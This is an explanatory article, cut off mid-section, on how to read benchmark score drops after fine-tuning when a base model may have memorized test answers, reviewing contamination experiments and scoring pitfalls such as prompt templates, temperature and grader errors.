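# Reading benchmark drops after fine-tuning when the base model may have memorized the test

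## What a lower score after fine-tuning can mean

Fine-tuning is extra training given to a working language model, usually to suit it to some job or make it safer to release. It often lowers the model's scores on unrelated tests. Suppose a model scores 78% on a public maths test, then 70% on the same test after its developer fine-tunes it to refuse dangerous requests. Most people would conclude that the model has become worse at maths. Researchers call this forgetting, or an alignment tax if the training was meant to make the model helpful, harmless or obedient.

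The lower score may mean that fine-tuning made the model worse at maths. But the test is public, so its questions and answers may also have been in the base model's training data, and the model may have got part of its original 78% by remembering answers. If fine-tuning disturbed only those memories, the score would fall in the same way, but the model would be as good at maths as before. We can't distinguish these cases from the two scores alone.

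### Training, tuning and testing

A language model first goes through pre-training, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to better predict each next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model's loss on a passage is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pre-training, but at this stage it is better at continuing documents than at answering questions.

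In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer further trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common RL method, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers apply such steps one after another, so one team can start from a model that another team has already tuned. To judge a single step, one compares the model just before it (the base model, even if someone had tuned it earlier) with the model just after it (the tuned model).

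The comparison usually uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, MATH has competition problems with worked solutions, HumanEval has short programming tasks, and MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Because the questions stay the same, scores can be compared across models and years, but the questions have also had years to spread across the web.

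### How test questions reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) describes two early audits. One found traces of all five benchmarks it examined in C4, a widely used collection of web text. The other, by GPT-3's developers, flagged more than 90% of that model's test sets. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, lists paraphrases, the document from which a question was drawn, and later discussion of the benchmark, as well as verbatim copies. A search for matching strings misses much of this material.

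Test data can also contaminate a model after pre-training. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) covers contamination during fine-tuning and after deployment as well. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model whose fine-tuning data included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, against 42.5% for the same model tuned on clean examples. So a base model that someone else has already fine-tuned may have memorized test answers during that tuning.

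*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of memorization. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let the models continue generating text after they had answered. Some produced other questions from the same test, which were not in the input, along with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80% of the GSM8K test set in this way, and the other three models reproduced between 1% and 5%. A model with a low figure may still have memorized more of the test, because the method counts only complete matches and the prompt may not bring out every answer the model has stored.

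### Exposure, memorization and score

A model can see a test question in training without memorizing the answer, and even a memorized answer may not raise its score. Magar and Schwartz separated these steps in a small experiment with BERT, an early language model. They mixed 100 copies of some labelled test sentences into the pre-training text, kept other test sentences out, and then fine-tuned the model on the task. Before fine-tuning, when the copies were mixed with the largest amount of ordinary text, the model filled in the labels of seen sentences 15 percentage points more accurately than those of unseen ones. After fine-tuning, this advantage was less than one point, so the model made almost no use of the labels it had memorized.

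The distinction also holds in newer models than BERT. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted five copies of two test sets early in a long stretch of further pre-training, using models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell as training continued to about the level of matching models trained without the planted copies. A before-and-after study beginning at that point would have started from a base score with little or no inflation (the part of a score due only to memorized items). Yet SFT or GRPO on clean data reopened a gap of more than two points between the contaminated and clean models in nearly every case. Fine-tuning can therefore bring memorized answers back into use as well as destroy them.

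*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure using invented tasks. Each task offered four values, and only a private key that could not be deduced from the task determined which was correct. For each model, Singh trained two add-on sets of weights, each on the keys to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same questions. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. These gains are modest, given that each key appeared 64 times in the training data and guessing alone gave 25%. The gains also vary too much to be used as a standard correction to other benchmark scores.

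### Four explanations for the same eight points

The simplest explanation for the fall from 78% to 70% is that the model lost skill. Fine-tuning changes weights that the old abilities depend on, so a model that used to solve two-step problems correctly may now get the second step wrong. It would make this mistake as often on new problems as on those from the benchmark.

A lower score can also mean that the model lost memorized answers. The main evidence is an experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), which pre-trained small models on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss when the pre-training text held fewer than ten copies and raised it when there were more than ten. But on altered problems, with new numbers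 and new answers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were getting better at predicting solutions to unfamiliar problems while getting worse at predicting the ones they had memorized. The paper concludes that a fall in test accuracy after supervised fine-tuning "may actually be a positive signal of decontamination".

The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much of any drop in a large model it explains. The largest model tested had 344 million parameters, a small fraction of what is now normal. Almost none of the models could solve an altered problem outright, so the improvement shows up in loss rather than in correct answers.

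A model can also keep a skill but fail to show it. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models on thousands of short factual answers and then gave them general tests. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on the four tests that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 on MMLU, where the researchers scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The tuned models had learned to answer briefly. On a test of following instructions, the median response shrank from 190 words to 20. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the share of responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. Much of the loss clearly came from how the models answered, though the MMLU result does not prove that all their reasoning skill survived, because MMLU requires little written reasoning. Refusals can lower a score in the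 same way (a safety-tuned model might decline a word problem about mixing chemicals), and so can a prompt that suited the base model but not the tuned one.

A score can also drop by chance. If the maths test has 200 questions and we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.4 points, so a drop of eight points is less than two standard errors. With 1,300 questions the standard error is 1.7 points, and the same drop is hard to explain by luck in the choice of questions. Scores on multiple-choice tests also include lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. On that assumption, a model that scores 70% with four options per question knows 60% of the answers and guessed the other 10% correctly. Any of those guesses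 could be wrong next time, even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

A drop can have more than one cause. In an eight-point drop, for example, three points could come from memorized answers the model no longer recalls and two from a formatting problem, while a real gain in skill could be offsetting some of the losses.

### How forgetting is usually computed

*Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which tunes a model on a manufacturer's technical reports, describes scoring general knowledge before and after fine-tuning as a widely adopted protocol. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write the calculation down. They average a model's scores over a set of benchmarks, call the average C, and define forgetting as

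F = C(base model) − C(tuned model).

One of their results looks much like the opening example. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers to favour the one people had judged more helpful. Its GSM8K score fell from 84.9% to 76.3%. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 76.9% to 71.5%, so F is about 5.4 points.

Other papers compute forgetting so that gains on some benchmarks cannot cancel losses on others. Shi and colleagues count an improved benchmark as zero, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) leaves improved benchmarks out. With either method, random rises no longer offset random falls, so a model that has not changed at all can show some forgetting. A plain average can instead understate forgetting. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) warns that averaging over benchmarks hides collapses like the one it reports, where tuning one model on medical questions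 took its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. A fall to almost nothing looks more like a change in how the model answers than the loss of all arithmetic, though the score alone cannot show which happened. Most earlier studies also examined only a small part of what people use these models for, according to *CapTrack* (2026), a review and test suite for forgetting.

All these versions assume that the base model's score measured skill. But a benchmark score counts correct answers, and the model may have worked out an answer, recalled it, or been able to do either. Suppose the maths test has 1,000 questions. The base model can work out 700 of them and has stored the answers to 150, including 70 it could work out anyway. It gets 780 right, so its score is inflated by 80 questions, or eight points. If fine-tuning erases every stored answer and leaves the skill untouched, the tuned model gets 700 right,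 and F comes to eight points of forgetting. That is correct in the sense that the model forgot the stored answers, but it lost no skill at maths. If fine-tuning had also taught it to work out 20 more questions, F would still come to six points, even though the model had improved at maths.

Counting the questions that flip from right to wrong gives limited evidence of why a score fell. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a model fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH after fine-tuning, and attributes the fall to forgotten knowledge, citing the 9.1% of questions that flipped. But a question can also flip because the model lost a memorized answer, or because it gave a correct solution in a format the scorer cannot read. Harmon and colleagues, whose method is based on counting such flips, warn that the flips they found may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has. *Misinformation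 Without Triggers* (2026) interprets a similar result more carefully. A model fell from 77.4% to 69.6% on MMLU after further training on truthful text, and the paper calls the losses consistent with forgetting "without identifying its mechanism".

### What depends on the reading

Suppose the eight-point drop follows fine-tuning with a new safety method. A developer who reads the drop as lost skill may well reject the method, or use less of it, because it seems to make the model worse at maths. If those points came from memorized test answers, the developer has turned down a safer model to keep points that didn't measure how well the model would handle a new problem. A hospital or manufacturer that gives up on tuning a model for its own field could be making the same mistake.

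Memorization can also distort comparisons between methods. Kim and colleagues use F to rank ways of choosing training data, and their own method shows 0.9 points of forgetting in the case above, against 5.4 for training on all the data. They report no check of whether the base model had memorized any of the five benchmarks. The ranking stands if it had memorized none of them. Otherwise, a method may score better partly because it disturbed the memorized answers less.

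Methods for reducing forgetting raise the same doubt more sharply, because many of them work by keeping the tuned model close to the base model. A common one mixes data resembling the old training data into the new. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reconstructs such data for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and judges the method a success because the average benchmark score held, at 39.2 against 39.0 for the original model. A model that had kept its skills would get that result whether or not it had also kept memorized answers. Nothing in the figures suggests that memorization played a part, but a method that preserved only memorized answers could also look successful on a contaminated test.

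The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A team that likes its new method can dismiss any drop as the model forgetting memorized test answers. If the model has actually lost the skill, users will discover the loss.

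## What further training does to memorized test answers

Outsiders rarely know which test answers a public model has memorized, so researchers deliberately add test questions to a model's training data. They then train the model further and track its scores.

Researchers measure how much memorization inflates scores in one of two ways. They can plant part of a test in the training data, keep the rest out, and compare one model's accuracy on the two parts. Or they can train two versions of a model on data that differ only in the planted questions, and compare the versions on the whole test. Apart from chance, any difference comes from the planted answers.

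Most of these experiments use small models, and they seem to conflict over whether fine-tuning damages memorized answers or revives them.

### Early evidence from BERT

Magar and Schwartz believed they had run the first controlled experiment on the question. BERT sometimes failed to use the labels it had memorized, depending on how they trained it. When they mixed 200 copies of the labelled sentences into a small body of ordinary text, the fine-tuned model was almost 40 percentage points more accurate on the sentences it had seen than on the others.

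The advantage also depended on when the copies appeared in pre-training. With 100 copies in the first third, it reached 17 points after fine-tuning. With the copies in the last third, there was no advantage, even though the model could still fill in many of the labels before fine-tuning. One cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It usually falls during pre-training, so late examples change the model less. When Magar and Schwartz held the rate constant, late copies gave a larger advantage.

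The results also depended on the random seed, a number that fixes random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. Of the three seeds with the largest advantage on seen sentences, two were among the three with the lowest accuracy on unseen ones. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model can therefore differ in both score inflation and skill, and a drop in one run may not recur in the next.

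BERT is a poor guide to current models because it fills in blanks instead of writing answers and needs fine-tuning before it can do the task. But the number and timing of the copies also matter in the later experiments.

### Memorized answers fade during pre-training

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained text-generating models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on web text with questions and answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks scattered through it. Some questions appeared four times, some as many as 144 times, and 10,000 were left out. The researchers first removed near-duplicates, because all the common benchmarks contained questions that repeated others or gave away their answers.

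Repeated test questions raised scores less when the model also trained on much more ordinary text. A common guideline, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is that the best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. At that amount, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on questions that weren't in its training data, 68% on those that appeared four times and 95% on those that appeared 144 times. With the smallest model, 12 copies of a question raised scores by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no measurable effect at 15 times. Developers now often train well beyond the Chinchilla amount. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as much.

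A model trained on more text might memorize less, or it might memorize the answers and then forget them. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers put all the copies of the planted questions into one early stretch of the smallest model's training. The model's loss on those questions fell sharply, then drifted back towards its loss on unseen questions as training continued on clean text. After training on clean text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount, the model was no more accurate on the planted questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on unseen ones.

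This depended on the clean text being new. When Bordt and colleagues instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the difference in loss shrank for a while and then settled above zero. Fine-tuning may be closer to this second case, because fine-tuning data sets are usually small and developers often go through them several times. The researchers warn that pre-training on new text differs from fine-tuning on a small data set in this respect.

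They also tested a larger public model, OLMo-7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of an intermediate version raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. The researchers then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Two of the benchmarks had no measurable inflation left, and the other two had about two points. The smaller OLMo-1B lost 96% of a 15-point gain in only 1% of its remaining training. Relative to their size, the two models forgot at almost the same rate, since OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters and needed about 5.9 times as much text.

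These results do not show how much a fine-tuning run would erase. OLMo-7B's extra training took 25,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens if each step was as large as OLMo-1B's. Most fine-tuning runs use a tiny fraction of that.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found much the same pattern in *Train Once, Answer All*, which ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about seven times the Chinchilla amount of text. Four copies of a question produced about one point of inflation, and 144 copies produced 19 points. When they repeated the test with all the copies in one early stretch, the questions with 144 copies kept a detectable advantage after the long stretch of clean text, so a model may never entirely forget heavy contamination. The questions with four copies also kept an advantage, but those with 12 or 36 did not. Memorization would not produce that pattern,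 and the researchers attributed it to differences between the groups of questions. Inflation of about a point is evidently close to the smallest this method can detect. Bordt led both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

*Hubble* (2025) is a set of models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained with and without planted text. Some of them became more accurate on three tests after training on the questions just once, but improved little or not at all on unseen questions from the same tests. When the planted questions listed the possible answers but the test asked the model to fill in a blank, extra copies made the model less accurate. So a tuned model's score could fall because it received the questions in a different layout, even if it had forgotten nothing.

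### How long an old update lasts

Part of this fading comes from a routine feature of training. AdamW, a widely used method for adjusting a model's weights, shrinks every weight slightly at each step before making the next adjustment. This is weight decay, and developers use it mainly to keep training stable and help the model generalize. It also shrinks whatever earlier steps added to the weights. After n further steps, the fraction of an old update that remains is

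w = (1 − λγ₁) × (1 − λγ₂) × … × (1 − λγₙ),

where λ is the weight-decay setting and γ₁ to γₙ are the learning rates at those steps. Bordt and colleagues call this the cumulative weight decay. With λ at 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each step keeps 99.997% of the old update. About 5% is left after 100,000 steps. More generally, the remaining fraction is sure to be below some small value ε once

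n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (λ × average learning rate),

which for 1% in this example means about 150,000 steps.

The researchers tested the formula by continuing to train a contaminated model with four values of λ. The model forgot faster at higher values, and in every case it forgot faster than the formula predicted. It also forgot with no weight decay, though more slowly. Decay therefore explains only part of the forgetting, and new updates presumably interfere with old ones as well.

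The formula needs only a model's training settings, so the researchers could apply it to models too expensive to experiment on. They estimated that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to almost nothing by the end, as had those from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. They concluded that the models had probably forgotten the data from those stretches. This conclusion is extrapolated from small models and doesn't cover most of Llama's training data. An early update can also have effects that remain after it decays, because it changes later training.

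By the same formula, though, a fine-tuning run of 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with λ still at 0.1, would leave 99.8% of every earlier update in place. If memorized answers disappear after such a run, the new updates must be overwriting them or changing when the model produces them, because weight decay is too weak to explain the loss.

### Fine-tuning models that had memorized MATH

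The experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can do this. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies of the MATH test in the training data. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so adding copies did not change the total.

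The test made up a very large share of the training text. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so ten copies made up 0.2% of the largest model's training text and 2% of the smallest model's. The maximum, 3,162 copies, made up nearly two-thirds of the largest model's training text, a far higher proportion than any one benchmark would have in an ordinary web collection.

With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the test problems. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. They were reciting memorized answers. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, no model they tested solved more than 0.04%. Larger models may depend less on exact wording. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on reworded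 versions of the benchmark's questions.

Memorization showed up in the loss well before it showed up in the scores. The researchers used results from models of different sizes to estimate the lowest loss a model could reach on the test if it were trained on clean text with unlimited computing power. Including a single copy of the test in training brought almost every model's loss below that level but did not noticeably improve their scores.

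Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems then raised the test loss of the models that had seen more than ten copies. By far the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning damaged the memorized solutions. A change of format does not explain the rise, because the planted problems and the fine-tuning problems had the same layout. The models also could not have lost much mathematical skill, because they had almost none.

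The researchers' claim that the models were also learning to generalize has weaker support. It depends on the altered problems, which kept the original wording and changed only the numbers and answers. Fine-tuning usually lowered the loss on these problems, by as much as 2.8 nats (the unit of loss). If that figure is an average per token, like the paper's other losses, the model was giving each token about 16 times its earlier probability on average. But a model that has memorized a solution ending in 12 will give a very low probability to a nearly identical one ending in 15, so anything that weakens that memory will lower the loss on the altered problem, even if the model has learned no maths. The improvement may therefore be partly the same forgetting, measured on different questions. Accuracy on the altered problems was too low to show whether the models had also learned to generalize.

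The paper's appendix gives detailed settings for pre-training but no learning rate or number of steps for fine-tuning, so we can't tell how intensive the fine-tuning was. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and copies. They interpret a lower score as decontamination, but for larger models this is still only a hypothesis.

### A score that fell when a clean model's rose

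Scores from larger models appear in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. In this experiment the researchers planted the questions during SFT, together with worked answers from a stronger model. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each, they trained one version on data that included test questions and another on clean data, then gave both versions a short round of GRPO on clean problems. These are the average scores on six science and mathematics tests:

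| Model | Version | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | contaminated | 47.2% | 45.6% | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | clean | 38.4% | 40.5% | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | contaminated | 40.7% | 41.7% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | clean | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the contaminated Qwen model's score by 1.7 points but raised the clean version's by 2.1, so someone who saw only the contaminated model would report a loss. The most likely reason is that the contaminated model lost some of its inflation, which fell from 8.8 points to 5.0. The contaminated Llama model's inflation fell less, from 7.4 points to 6.3, and its score still rose. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so changes of a point or two are weak evidence. Still, this pattern is what the mechanism proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues would produce in the scores of a model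 of useful size.

Most of the inflation survived in both models. The paper gives a higher figure of 7.1 points for what remained in Qwen because it compares the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before GRPO. The researchers also gave a contaminated model four more passes of SFT on clean data, and its scores kept rising. Further training does not reliably remove memorized answers, even recently learned ones.

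### Fine-tuning can also revive memorized answers

In contrast, Kocyigit and Yildirim found that contaminated models regained an advantage after clean fine-tuning. They used versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 that had only been pre-trained. They planted five copies of GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python tasks) in the first 2 billion tokens of further pre-training, then trained on 23 billion clean tokens. After the clean tokens, the contaminated models had forgotten the answers by the standard Bordt and colleagues used.

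Fine-tuning on the two benchmarks' own training questions reopened gaps, most of them between two and four points. In every model but the smallest, SFT produced a larger gap than GRPO. The answers had evidently left some trace that ordinary scoring did not detect. Bordt and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so their experiments could not have shown whether those models retained such a trace.

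To check whether the planted questions had simply taught the models something useful, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on HumanEval and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After SFT, the contaminated models' extra advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they were also ahead on HumanEval and GSM-Plus, though by less. On the maths tests, the part of the advantage confined to GSM8K tended to grow with model size after SFT and to shrink with model size after GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that GRPO helped the models gain more general skill from the leaked questions, partly because the questions were of high quality and the planted copies used exactly the same prompt as the later evaluation.

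An advantage on a second test does not prove that a model has gained skill, though. GSM-Plus is made from GSM8K, so a memorized solution could help with both. Even when two tests have separate questions, training on one can raise the score on the other. When Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a school science test, its score on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points.

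The gaps are also small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so under the paper's formula, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models that each score about 50% is 3.8 points, nearly as large as the biggest gap. MBPP has fewer questions, so its margin is wider. These margins leave out the variation between training runs with different seeds, which mattered in BERT. The gaps together are stronger evidence than any single one, because almost every comparison after fine-tuning favoured the contaminated model by more than two points. However, the SFT and GRPO results for each model start from the same pair of pre-trained versions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

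### Why the experiments disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after fine-tuning, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones after fine-tuning both. Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated MATH models also started with near-perfect scores and almost no skill, so fine-tuning could damage little except memorized answers, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had almost no score inflation left to lose. The copy counts do not conflict either, since five copies is fewer than the ten at which fine-tuning stopped lowering the loss on MATH.

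| Experiment | Largest model | How the answers went in | Later training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo | 7 billion parameters | Four copies, midway through pre-training | More pre-training text | 87% of a 17-point gain disappeared |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 344 million | Up to 3,162 copies, throughout pre-training | SFT on MATH training problems | Test loss rose if there were more than ten copies |
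| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* | 8 billion | Worked answers, during SFT | GRPO on clean problems | Inflation fell from 8.8 to 5.0 points (Qwen) and from 7.4 to 6.3 (Llama) |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 4 billion | Five copies, then 23 billion clean tokens | SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' training questions | Inflation rose from near zero to mostly 2–4 points |

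Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so any account of the differences is partly guesswork. The dose is the best understood of them. *The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper by several of the researchers behind the MATH experiment, argues that memorization depends on a model's capacity and on how far its overall training loss would fall if it memorized the test. If so, the test's share of the training text matters more than the number of copies. Assuming a typical question with its answer takes 200 to 300 tokens, Kocyigit and Yildirim's five copies made up only about 0.01% of the added text, while the MATH models with ten copies had at least 20 times that share. The MATH experiment offers some support for this view, because when the researchers lengthened pre-training without adding copies, loss on the test fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones.

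When a model saw the answers may explain as much as how many times it saw them. The MATH copies continued to the end of pre-training, so fine-tuning was those models' first training without them. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget fastest soon after seeing the answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had already been through that period, and the memorization that remained may have been harder to remove. If so, a base model that learned test answers recently has more inflation to lose than one that saw them early in pre-training.

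Model size can affect the benchmark drop in either direction. A larger model memorizes more from the same number of copies and, if OLMo is typical, needs to train on more text to forget them. But it may also be able to work out an answer it has memorized, so it could still get a MATH problem right after forgetting the stored answer, whereas a tiny model would get it wrong.

Results also depend on what the researchers measured. Loss can change when memory weakens slightly, even if no answers change. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others, so even a faint memory can raise its score. A memorized written solution has to come out entirely correct. If a model gives each correct token a 99% chance, and its output is sampled at random, it will reproduce a 200-token solution exactly only about 13% of the time. This helps explain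 why more random sampling removed most of the inflation in the MATH models. The same amount of forgetting could therefore cause a large drop on a maths test and none on MMLU.

The similarity between the tuning data and the test probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Kocyigit and Yildirim used the same prompt wording in the planted copies, in SFT and in the evaluation. Training on that wording may have brought out memorized solutions by teaching the models to respond to it with a solution. But Schaeffer and colleagues also matched the layout of their fine-tuning problems to the planted ones, and their heavily contaminated models still got worse at predicting the test solutions.

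Memorization can thus make a loss of skill look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's real skill on the maths test by three points. If it also makes the model forget memorized answers that had added five points, the score falls by eight points, from 78% to 70%. If it instead makes the model start using memorized answers that it wasn't using before, and this adds three points, the score stays at 78% and hides the loss. When the base model is contaminated, there is therefore reason to distrust a steady score as well as a falling one.

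### Tuning on unrelated data

All the fine-tuning in these experiments used the test's own training questions or similar reasoning problems. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which researchers planted a test, tuned the model on something unrelated, such as refusals or ordinary conversation, and measured how much of the inflation remained. This is a serious gap, because claims of an alignment tax usually concern that kind of tuning. The OLMo experiment did use general text, but far more of it than a safety or chat data set contains.

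The closest evidence comes from research on copyrighted text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) concludes that the tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant hides memorized books without removing them, and that later fine-tuning can bring long passages back. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) also treats it as well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized earlier, and shows pieces of *New York Times* articles that a fine-tuned ChatGPT produced.

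If memorized test answers behave like memorized passages from books, a score that falls after safety tuning could rise again after the next round of training, with no change in skill either time. But reciting a page of a novel is a different task from answering a maths question, and a chat model may refuse to recite for reasons that don't apply to a test. The missing experiment would compare two versions of a base model, one with a test planted in its training data and one without. Researchers would give both the same safety tuning, then score them on the original questions and on altered ones. A fall that appeared only in the contaminated version, and only on the original questions, would be good evidence that safety tuning can remove score inflation without harming skill.

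## First check: whether the drop is real and not an artefact of scoring

A drop means little if the two models took the test under different conditions, or if the scoring program misread one model's answers. Looking for such faults is cheaper than looking for memorization, so it makes sense to start here. The check has five steps:

1. Score both models on the same questions with the same settings.
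2. Repeat the scoring with several random seeds.
3. Count the questions that flipped in each direction.
4. On multiple-choice tests, allow for lucky guesses.
5. Read the tuned model's answers to the questions it lost.

### The same questions and settings

A fair comparison uses the same questions, prompt, sampling settings, length limit and scoring program for both models. A base score copied from an earlier paper may come from a run that differed in any of these.

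The prompt alone can move a score by more than 20 points. Chat models expect a template, which is a fixed set of markers around the user's message and the model's reply. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with and without the official template:

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
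| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |

The "Instruct" versions had learned the template during tuning and scored about the same with or without it. The other two had not, and using it lowered their scores by 27.6 and 21.6 points. So the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version is 5.2 points without the template and 32.2 points with it.

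Identical settings are therefore not always fair settings. Here the template favours the tuned models, so using it throughout could hide a real loss. Changing the prompt between tests can also create a false one. Suppose a team scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the template, fine-tuned it so lightly that nothing changed, and then scored it with the template. It would report a drop of more than 20 points. The safest course is to score both models both ways. If the tuned model still scores lower when each model has the prompt that suits it best, the prompt is unlikely to be the cause. (Wu and colleagues also found signs that these base models had memorized much of MATH-500, so the template may have interfered with recall as well as skill.)

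Both models also need to be scored at the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. In the MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen ten or fewer copies of the test, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A team that scored a contaminated base model at temperature 0 and the tuned model at temperature 1 could see a large drop even if the tuning had done nothing.

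Length limits can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues stopped answers at 4,096 tokens, while Harmon and colleagues allowed most models about 32,000. A model that has learned to reason at length may reach the lower limit before it gives an answer.

The scoring program may also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions correct. They worked with the developers to fix the error, and warn that scores from one of the program's MATH tasks may be wrong if they date from before 23 August 2025. Such an error may not cancel out when the same program scores both models. If the program rejects certain ways of writing an answer, and fine-tuning makes the model use them more often, the score will fall. Scoring the reference solutions is a quick way to find this kind of error, and anyone who has saved the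 models' answers can rescore them without running the models again.

### Repeating the measurement

A single run isn't enough, and this is clearest on small tests. AIME, an American school mathematics competition that researchers often use to test reasoning, has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error of the score is about nine points, so a drop of eight points could easily be luck.

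Results from Wu and colleagues show how misleading a single run can be. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 16.7% on the 2025 questions in a greedy run (five correct answers), but averaged 6.9% over 16 randomly sampled runs (about two). On the 2024 questions, the greedy run scored 13.3%, lower than the sampled average of 18.3%. A team that compared a greedy score before fine-tuning with a sampled average afterwards could report a ten-point loss on the 2025 questions and a five-point gain on the 2024 questions, even if the model hadn't changed.

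Averaging over many runs removes most of the randomness in the models' answers, but AIME still has only 30 questions, and another 30 of the same difficulty might suit one of the models better. Testing both models on the same questions removes part of this uncertainty, but a drop that appears only on AIME is still weak evidence of anything.

Greedy decoding doesn't make scores perfectly repeatable either. *Spectral Unforgetting*, which used it throughout, reports drift of about one point in either direction and treats changes of less than three points as no change. But it fine-tuned each model only once on each task. Rescoring can confirm that a particular model scores lower, but finding out whether the method tends to lower scores requires repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds. In the BERT experiments described earlier, different seeds produced different amounts of skill and inflation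 from the same base model. Someone who has only one released model can't repeat its training, and should limit any claim about a drop to that model.

### Counting flips in both directions

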